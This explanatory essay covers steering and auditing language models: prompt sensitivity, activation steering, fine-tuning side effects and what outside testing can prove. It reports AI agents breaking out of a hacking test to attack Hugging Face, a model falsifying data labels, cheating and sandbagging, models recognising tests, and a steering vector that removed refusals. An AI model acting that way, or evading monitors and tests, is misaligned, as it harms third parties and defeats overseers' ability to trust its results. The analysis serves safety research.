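These explanations are compatible. A model can write antisemitic text because it has learned from such text, and training to please users can make it follow a hostile user's lead. An instruction to be provocative then makes such replies more likely, and it is ambiguous about how far the model should go. Full Fact underestimates prompts when it expects changes to them to affect only Grok's style. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, adding a little trivia was enough to ruin GPT-5 Mini's mathematics.

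xAI would not have needed to understand the network's mechanism to find a harmful instruction. It could have removed the instructions one at a time, run the chatbot on hostile posts and compared the replies. Testing before release might well have revealed the problem, since hostile posts are common on X. Full Fact is right that no test can cover every input, but this was a likely one. Grok's system prompts are also public, which reduces access opacity and lets outsiders look for such instructions themselves.

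### OpenAI's agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

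In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Ambiguous wording may contribute to such failures, because a short task description cannot list everything an agent must leave alone. But METR's finding suggests that training contributes more. Training that rewards high scores can also strengthen behaviour that raises the score in ways the developers never wanted. An instruction to stay within limits then competes with this learned tendency, so clearer wording may not be enough.

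Knowing the mechanism could help more here than in Grok's case. An agent may take thousands of steps, and developers can't test every situation it might create. If they could detect the start of an attempt to access the scoring program, they could stop the agent before it acted. They could also have prevented the break-in without understanding the neural network, by blocking the agents' access to outside systems.

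### The causes of the failures

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity to wording, where equivalent prompts produce different results, from failures caused by a vague or incomplete task. Only the user or developer can fully repair a vague task, because even a perfect understanding of the model's mechanism would not reveal what they meant.

| Failure | Likely main cause | Would knowing the mechanism have prevented it? |
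|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 answers "yes" to nearly every legal question | Training that does not carry over to this format | Perhaps, but trying a simpler prompt was enough |
| Models miss an exact word count | Inadequate training for this kind of instruction | Only if it led to better training, and a program can already check the count |
| A user's request overrides the system prompt | Conflicting instructions, with training that does not settle every conflict | It might help developers find conflicts they had not tested |
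| Grok's antisemitic posts | An ambiguous instruction, together with training to please users | Probably unnecessary, since tests on hostile posts could have revealed it |
| OpenAI's agents go beyond their task | Training that rewards high scores | Possibly, if it gave warning before the agents acted |

These judgements are uncertain, because most of the studies and reports describe what models did without testing why.

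There is some evidence that ambiguous wording makes results less stable. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite 12,000 instructions in ten ways each and another score the responses out of 100. Instructions with technical terms and explicit actions, such as "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs", tended to give steadier results. Automatically adding such phrases reduced variation in code-writing tasks by 40.7%. But only one model generated the responses, and some of the rewrites were deliberately ambiguous. The researchers also report that scores varied less for prompts with higher average scores, which is partly unavoidable because scores close to 100 have little room to rise.

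The other causes are harder to identify because the internal workings of models are poorly understood. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) says that the mechanism behind sensitivity to wording "remains poorly understood", and reports that a prompt's template affects the scores of possible next tokens more than the question does. If developers knew why templates have so much influence, they might be able to predict which ones will fail, rather than having to test them as they do now.

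Sadrieh's experiments suggest that better training can reduce the problem without such an explanation. Training algorithms calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to improve the model's answer. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same instruction. For 57% of the weights, the gradients for at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients in the ordinary way cancelled out about a fifth of the total adjustment.

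One of Sadrieh's remedies uses only the adjustments that go in the same direction as the majority. If, for example, three phrasings call for changes of +3, +2 and −2 to a weight, ordinary training applies the average, +1. His method drops the −2 and applies the average of the other two, +2.5. In models where he retrained all the weights, methods of this kind nearly halved the variation on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. He needed access to the gradients but did not need to know what any of the weights did.

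## Does access to a model's internals give better control than prompting?

Only people with white-box access, meaning permission to read and change a model's weights, activations and gradients, can use Sadrieh's remedy. They can retrain a model or edit its activations while it runs, which a customer who can only write prompts cannot do. In 2023 this difference led to a dispute about whether neural networks are black boxes at all.

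### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the research group EleutherAI, called neural networks white boxes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research. She compared training a network with raising a child:

1. Parents cannot observe or change most of what happens in a child's brain. They have to rely on example, reward and punishment, which work surprisingly well but not reliably.
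2. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network at essentially no cost.
3. An algorithm called backpropagation can therefore calculate which small change to each weight would most improve the network's score, on any criterion the developers specify.
4. The calculation covers everything in the network, including any secret plan to harm people. Training would almost surely make such a plan less likely, because the plan does nothing to improve the score.
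5. Developers therefore have far more power to shape a network than parents have to shape a child.

Later that year Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the white-box argument in the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had already objected to the term in an online exchange with Belrose. His argument went as follows:

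1. A trained network is like a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation.
2. Permission to change any number does not tell anyone which number to change. Someone who walks past a dumpster could easily take the suitcase of money inside, but won't if they don't know it is there.
3. Most software engineers would say that a compiled program of one terabyte is closer to a black box than a white one, even though they could inspect every bit of it.
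4. Being easy to alter is different from being easy to understand. A black box can have plenty of knobs on the outside. Nobody can adjust an old thermostat with a broken dial, but anyone can learn in half a minute how it works.
5. Access alone therefore does not make a network a white box.

Belrose answered that, unlike a compiled program, a neural network is differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how to adjust its weights towards a desired behaviour. She said she could retrain a network with a trillion weights to do many things without first knowing what the weights meant. Pope made the same point to another critic in a reply to *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He said the white-box claim had almost nothing to do with interpretability and held even if the person training the system had no idea how it worked.

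Belrose and Pope were right that developers face no access opacity, and Byrnes was right that they still face mechanistic opacity. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asked everyone to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box" and proposed two statements that both sides could accept. The first is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it does not answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitched left in thin air could soon explain why. The second is that anyone who trains a model can view all its weights and activations and adjust the weights by gradient descent, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain.

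### What training can miss

Agreeing on the words does not settle whether training would remove a hidden plan, as the fourth step of Belrose's argument claims. Gradient descent repeatedly applies the rule

new weights = old weights − η∇L,

where L is the loss on the training examples, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the size of the step. The gradient covers every weight, but L covers only the training examples. Suppose some weights affect the output only when a text mentions the year 2031, and no training text does. Changing those weights would not change L, so their gradient is zero and the rule leaves them alone.

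Pope and Belrose argued that training would dismantle the circuitry behind a secret plan and reuse it for something that improves the score. This is plausible if the circuitry is active during training and interferes with something useful, but much less certain if it stays inactive until the model is in use.

A badly chosen criterion causes a different problem. Marks, who later disputed what the DeepMind experiment on sparse autoencoders showed, described this problem in a comment on Byrnes's post. Suppose that during training people press a thumbs-up button whenever a reply makes them happy, and only then. A model that tries to make people happy gets the same score as one that tries to get the button pressed, so developers cannot select the first using the score alone. Marks agreed with Belrose and Pope that white-box access gives developers an advantage they would not have with humans,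 but he doubted that it was enough for systems much smarter than people.

They also disagreed about jailbreaks. Pope and Belrose did not accept that jailbreaks show AI to be hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way for a person to control a model. Marks replied that a developer who wanted a model never to write racist text has failed if a user can get it to do so with a little effort, even though the user has succeeded. This fits the distinction between steering and assurance, since a jailbreak shows that someone can steer the model and so reduces the developer's assurance.

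Belrose's claim was about training, which she contrasted with prompt engineering in another comment on the post. She thought prompts alone would still give developers an advantage over parents, because developers can run many controlled experiments. The dispute therefore leaves open whether people with white-box access can in practice steer a model better than people who write good prompts.

### Activation steering

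Activation steering leaves both the weights and the prompt unchanged. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, Anthropic steered with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Bigelow and colleagues used a simpler method, called difference in means, which needs only two contrasting sets of texts. For a developer who wants more formal replies, the steps are:

1. Collect some formal texts and some informal ones on the same subjects.
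2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set, and subtract the informal average from the formal one.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the same layer.

If h stands for the activations, v for the steering vector and α for the strength, then

v = mean(h for formal texts) − mean(h for informal texts)

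h′ = h + αv.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and the averages are (5, 6) for formal texts and (2, 2) for informal ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes an extra step that scales the vector to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt produces the activations (2, 1), steering with a strength of 5 adds (3, 4) and changes them to (5, 5).

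Subtracting the averages removes what the two sets have in common, such as their subjects, but keeps every difference between them, including any the developer did not intend. If the formal texts are also longer, the vector will probably make replies longer as well as more formal.

The strength of the steering vector is hard to choose because increasing it weakens the information already in the activations. Most language models rescale a vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, so its direction matters more than its length. Suppose the original activations have length 10 and the steering vector, at right angles to them, has length 1. The table shows how closely their sum points in each of the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

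| Strength | Match with the original activations | Match with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

At a strength of 2, the later layers receive nearly the same input as before, so the reply may hardly change. At 50, they receive nearly the same vector at every token, whatever the text is. The model then has little information left about the user's question or the word it just wrote, and its writing becomes repetitive or incoherent. A developer has to look for a strength in between, where the reply shows the trait and still makes sense.

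### Vectors against prompts

AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, compared prompting, fine-tuning and several ways of editing activations on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Prompting was the best way to make a model express a given concept, and fine-tuning came second. AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that such descriptions do not define a behaviour. They also point out that AxBench took its test questions from a general collection instead of choosing ones that suited each concept.

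The researchers' own benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts in three areas: personality, sentiment and features of language. The concepts have three levels of detail. In the sentiment area, for example, the model must show enthusiasm at the broadest level, express it through celebratory emphasis at the next, and use the word "hooray" at the most detailed. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they compared prompts with vectors, using 70 examples for training, 5 for tuning and 30 questions for testing.

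Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 4 for how well it expressed the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The researchers combined the grades in a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

A single low grade lowers this average sharply. A reply with grades of 4, 4 and 1 scores only 2, while one with three grades of 3 scores 3. A vector that produces enthusiastic but garbled text therefore cannot get a high score. The table gives the average scores for Gemma-2-9B across the three areas.

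| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on the examples (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For broad aims, the difference-in-means vector and the trained vector both did about as well as the prompts. For exact wording, the difference-in-means vector did not work, and the trained vector did much worse than the prompts. On the two other models, a trained vector also matched a plain instruction for broad aims, but prompts with three examples did better than both.

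Vectors probably fail at exact wording because the same vector is added at every token. This can make a whole reply sound more excited, but "hooray" should appear only once or twice, where it fits. A vector strong enough to guarantee the word may also make the model repeat it. A prompt can specify the word, and attention can bring in that information where the word fits.

For broad aims on Gemma, the difference-in-means vector scored higher than the prompt without examples on the concept grade alone, averaging 3.02 against 2.66. It lost this advantage when the other two grades were included, which shows the trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent.

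The comparison was fair to the vectors in that Xu and colleagues tuned each vector's strength on separate examples, whereas they used at most three examples in the prompts and did not search for better wording. But the models were small, and a benchmark where the goal is to produce "hooray" suits prompts, because anyone who can name the target can also write it in an instruction.

### Extracting concepts

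A study published in Science in February 2026 was more favourable to internal methods. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the researchers found and manipulated 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations, in large open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. For each concept, the method needed fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

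Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the work. They label texts by whether they contain a concept, and train a predictor on the model's activations at each layer. They then look for the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the predictor's output. To steer the model, they add this direction at every layer and token, with a strength that depends on the concept and the model.

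The predictor does not have to be linear, so it can find concepts that a difference in means would miss. Suppose an activation x is 2 or −2, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so the difference in means is also 0. The predictor f(x) = x²/4 gives 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Its slope is 1 at x = 2 and −1 at x = −2. These slopes would cancel out if averaged, so the method averages their squares, which shows that x matters. With many activations, it averages a matrix of products of slopes and uses it to find the direction in which the average squared slope is largest.

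Directions can also be added together. Beaglehole and colleagues combined one for dishonesty with one for Shakespearean English, and the model gave dishonest answers in that style. A user could request the same combination in a prompt, so adding directions is useful but not yet an advantage over prompting.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the paper's senior researchers, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". In a revised version of the paper, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) claim more narrowly that steering can improve a model's capabilities beyond what standard prompting achieves, for example in translating programs from Python to C++.

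This is consistent with SteerEval, because making a model better at a task is different from making it express a concept. But the prompt search by Agrawal and colleagues showed that prompting can do better than standard prompts. A fair test would give both methods the same examples and the same number of trials.

The researchers also used a vector to weaken a model's concept of refusal, and the model then gave instructions for using cocaine. A plain request clearly would not have achieved this. A well-designed jailbreak prompt might, but the vector needs no clever wording, and the developer's system prompt may not protect against it. Anyone with the weights of an open model can make such a change, so white-box access gives both attackers and developers more control. The researchers could not test closed commercial models.

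They found that newer and larger models were easier to steer in this way, much as Bowman had reported of other control techniques.

Large models can also partly undo the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it was answering a mathematics question. The model sometimes corrected itself and returned to the question. The researchers did not test whether it would also resist steering towards harmful content. Such resistance would give some protection against attackers, but it might also make the model harder for developers to steer.

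### Reading activations to detect a problem

Internal access has a clearer advantage in detection. Beaglehole and colleagues compared ways to detect text containing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They tested detectors that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B against two models that they asked for a judgement. The table gives the accuracy on two datasets, HaluEval and FAVA.

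| Detector | HaluEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked in a prompt | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked in a prompt | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Linear regression on the activations | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| The researchers' nonlinear method | 93.8% | 68.4% |

On HaluEval, Llama's activations contained far more information about the hallucinations than its answers did. The linear detector was nearly as accurate as the nonlinear one, so most of the improvement came from reading the activations and training on labelled examples rather than from the nonlinearity.

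The results for FAVA are much less impressive, since the difference between the best detector and GPT-4o is well within the measurement uncertainty. The prompted Llama model's 54.3% is also worse than it looks, because the model missed every text that contained a hallucination.

A detector trained on labelled examples may also learn a quirk of those examples, like the formatting quirk that the DeepMind team found in its data. The researchers partly addressed this by using directions learned from question-answering examples to detect hallucinations in more general text. The best detector was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the prompted Llama model, a much smaller improvement than on the original task.

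AxBench also found that simple methods that read activations were better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Detecting a concept only requires a direction that correlates with it, but steering also requires that the rest of the network uses that direction and that developers can change it without damaging anything else.

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a particular skill or manner. It changes the weights, so the effect lasts without any instruction in the prompt. It can also use thousands of examples, far more than a developer would want to include in every prompt. A user cannot ask the model to ignore the instruction, because there is none in the context, although other text may still change the model's behaviour.

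The disadvantage is that the same weights take part in many behaviours. The simplest case is a single artificial neuron with weights w and output w · x. If e is the error on a training example x₁, one training step adds ηe x₁ to the weights. The output for any other input x₂ then changes by

ηe (x₁ · x₂).

If x₁ is (1, 0) and the step raises its output by 1, the output for (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6, although that input was not in the training data. The output for (0, 1) does not change, because it is at right angles to x₁. The same rule holds approximately for small steps in a whole network if we replace each x with the gradient of its output. Training on one prompt therefore affects the output for every other prompt whose gradient is not at right angles to the first. This lets training generalise to new questions, but it also causes side effects.

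Fine-tuning can have severe side effects. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on the insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

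The difference suggests that the model learned something like the character of a malicious assistant, which the first set of examples implied and the second did not. On the Bayesian account of prompting, examples in a context can also raise the probability of a whole character, but the effect ends when the developer removes them. After fine-tuning, it remains in the weights. A developer who tested only the code the model wrote would not have found this effect.

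In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to detect and limit such changes. They calculated difference-in-means vectors for undesirable traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They got the contrasting replies by telling the model to show the trait or avoid it. Movement along one of these vectors during fine-tuning was a good sign that the model was acquiring the trait, even when the training data were not about it. The researchers could also use the vectors to pick out the training examples most likely to cause the change.

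Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning weakened the trait but could also make the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. If the vector already makes the model flatter people, examples of flattery produce little error, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The developers then remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

A prompt could not have replaced these vectors entirely, because the researchers used them to measure and limit changes to the weights. But they used prompts to find the vectors. This worked because the network already represented flattery, and the researchers did not have to explain how.

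### Choosing a method

A prompt is usually the best choice when a developer can describe the desired behaviour and recognise it in a reply, as when a bank wants replies in French. It works on closed models, other people can read it, and the developer can correct it in seconds. In SteerEval, a plain instruction matched the best activation-steering vector on broad aims and did much better on exact wording.

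Vectors and fine-tuning are more useful than a system prompt for a trait that should persist through a long conversation, because later messages can weaken the prompt. A developer can add a vector at every new token, or put the trait in the weights. The context can still affect both. According to the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues, enough contrary examples can outweigh a vector.

Internal methods may also help when people can recognise a behaviour but not describe it. An editor might sort articles into those that sound like her newspaper and those that don't, without being able to explain the difference. The sorted articles would be enough to calculate a vector or fine-tune a model. But she could also put a few of them in a prompt, and in SteerEval, prompting with examples worked better than using a vector. Fine-tuning has an advantage if she needs hundreds of articles to convey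 the style.

Access to a model's internals is most useful for detecting problems that its replies do not reveal. A bank, for example, could use a prompt to instruct its chatbot and a detector on the model's activations to catch some of its false statements. The bank would have to run an open model or rely on the developer to provide the detector, and outside auditors depend on the developer in the same way.

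## What can testing from outside not establish about a prompted model?

Auditors who cannot read a model's activations have to judge it by its replies, which are often enough to show that a prompt steers the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed, by accident, to include internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

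The clearer instructions worked. But a company that wants assurance needs to know how often the model would still go wrong in real use, and the tests can show that only under certain conditions.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

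p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million clean runs.

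If the testers do see failures, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. AISI's 2 failures in 500 runs therefore give an upper bound of about 1.3%, three times the rate it observed.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. Neither assumption usually holds for language models.

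### Repeated prompts

Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts with 100 runs each. If some prompts are much more likely than others to make the model fail, the repeated runs add less information than new prompts would. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between prompts.

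| ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

When ρ is 1, the model either always fails on a prompt or never does, so 99 of the 100 runs add no information. Testers who have seen no failures cannot estimate ρ from their results, because the results do not vary. They can avoid the problem by using 3,000 different prompts, provided these are not minor variations on a few ideas.

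Failures in real use can also come in clusters. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on others, and people can share it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages. An average failure rate of 0.1% could therefore mean a thousand unrelated mistakes spread over a year or a thousand copies making the same mistake in one afternoon.

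### Prompts the testers did not use

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that prompts had a large effect on Astra's honesty. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's simulated research task. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs, in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

Someone who had seen only the 20,000 clean runs would have calculated an upper bound of 0.015%. That bound is sound for prompts with the explanation, but the observed rate without the explanation was 0.17%, about 11 times the bound. Businesses write their own system prompts and users write whatever they like, so a developer's tests cover only a small part of what the model will receive.

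Attackers increase the difference between tests and use because they look for prompts that make the model fail. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model would read while working. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

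Testers also have to notice the failures. If they detect only a share s of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor found no misbehaviour at the highest severity level. This gives a bound of about 55 in a million if the monitor misses nothing, and 110 in a million if it misses half. The monitor relied on Astra's written reasoning, which is less revealing than that of Astra's predecessor.

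### Recognising a test

Bowman worried that a model might learn to behave well only when it recognised a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it can make good results misleading even if the testers chose the right tasks.

Test recognition can greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of its reasoning texts at the highest reasoning effort. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 50.6% of 3,000 clean runs, only the other 1,482 are informative and the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. If such a model recognises every test, even if it doesn't always say so, the runs provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in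 Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model for this reason.

Companies published several measurements in 2026, but not all of them measure the same thing. The figures for Claude come from the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which takes them from Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model.

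| Model | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | Apollo's tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | The same, at the same reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks in which the reasoning suggested awareness of a test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | The same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | Anthropic's audits in which internal signs of test awareness seemed to affect a choice |
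| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | The same |

In each pair, the newer model has the higher figure. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that stronger models more easily notice invented data or inconsistencies in the replies of simulated tools. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next. The kind of test also matters, since Astra showed awareness far less often in coding tasks that OpenAI had rebuilt from its employees' real work than in Apollo's tests.

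These figures do not measure how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's report. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line might also have hinted at what the testers wanted, whether or not the model would have recognised the test without it.

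Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that models can behave worse in tests than in real use, according to Infobae. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real coding work. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. When a model's reasoning correctly identified the purpose of the test, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When the reasoning misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, the model succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warnings as a trick. The match between tests and real cases was only approximate, but the result shows why testers cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that it behaves worse in real use.

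Other researchers found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic also reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8.

A model's responses are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of six open models that separated test questions from ordinary conversations. In every model they found a layer where the direction ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which responses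 contained one.

The separation is far from perfect, and the direction may partly reflect style, since test questions differ from conversations in style as well as purpose. But adding the direction to the activations made three models mention testing more often. Like the earlier experiment with the Jacobian lens, this suggests that the networks use the direction.

### What auditors can do with more access

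Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see more than replies. Their starting point is that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, such as those behind the rule of three. They then describe what more access would add:

1. With the gradients, auditors can search for harmful prompts much more efficiently, including strings of nonsense that a person would never try.
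2. By fine-tuning the model on a few examples, they can find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that the developer trained it not to display.
3. With the activations, they can look for evidence that a problem is absent. If nothing in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, for example, the model has no basis for flattering each group's opinions.
4. With the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, they can trace problems to their causes and decide what to test next.

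Companies worry that such access would let their models leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on a company's servers without copying the weights, or work on its premises. Financial auditors already see confidential records under strict legal duties, and more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

Researchers have tried to test the value of access with auditing games, in which they give a model a hidden fault and ask others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered it. This shows that an audit can uncover something a model conceals, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how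 often audits would succeed. A team also cannot repeat the game once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models to test it on. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The agent questioned a model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

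The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% without using the activations. It had another model write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. This text sometimes revealed what the models would not disclose in chat.

Internal tools helped less. On the easiest models to audit, five of these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the tools lowered it by three or four points. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming tests, but the agent did not recognise that they were closely related to the hidden behaviour.

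This is evidence that internal access doesn't automatically make an audit better, but it isn't a reason to withhold that access. An auditor with full access can still use every outside tool. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the agent, might also make better use of the internal ones. None of the tools gave the agent the training documents, which would probably have revealed many of the behaviours at once. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another auditing game in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Similarly, the newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI wrote of its model Astra that if it covertly tried to do badly on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

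A calculation shows how little a clean audit can prove. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit finds such faults 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

For the hardest models in AuditBench, the success rate averaged over all tools was 22.2%. At that rate, the chance would fall only to 8%. The success rate for a commercial model is unknown, because nobody can count the faults that every audit has missed.

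### Approval without an explanation

People approve many complex things without a full explanation of how they work, as they did with aspirin. Regulators approve a new drug for a particular use after trials, then keep collecting reports of side effects because trials can miss rare ones. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no such case. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand a complete explanation of a language model before anyone uses it.

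The comparison works best where a developer can restrict what the model does. Just as a double pendulum with too little energy never flips, a bank's chatbot with no means of transferring money cannot transfer it, whatever the user types. If the surrounding software is secure, the bank can be sure of this without understanding the network or running thousands of tests. But it has no similar guarantee that the chatbot will never give a customer false information about a fee.

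Monitoring also works for a prompted model, up to a point. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, and a monitor can catch failures that testing did not reveal. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are usually recognisable from the actions alone. Without readable reasoning, it is much harder to tell deliberately poor work from an honest mistake. Monitoring is most useful when someone can stop or reverse the harm in time, as with a mistaken refund, and less useful once an agent has sent out confidential files.

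The comparison with drugs is weaker for the tests themselves. A model may respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a drug has the same chemical effect inside and outside a trial. The texts a chatbot will receive are also much harder to describe than the patients and doses a drug trial covered. Finally, a company can change a model's weights or system prompt without telling its customers, while a tablet stays the same after approval.

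So whether tests are enough depends on how the model is used. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for a chatbot that drafts letters for an employee to check. If an agent works unsupervised on a power company's systems, tests would have to rule out far rarer failures, and the developers would have to show that the model had not passed by recognising that it was being tested.

### Looking inside and finding nothing

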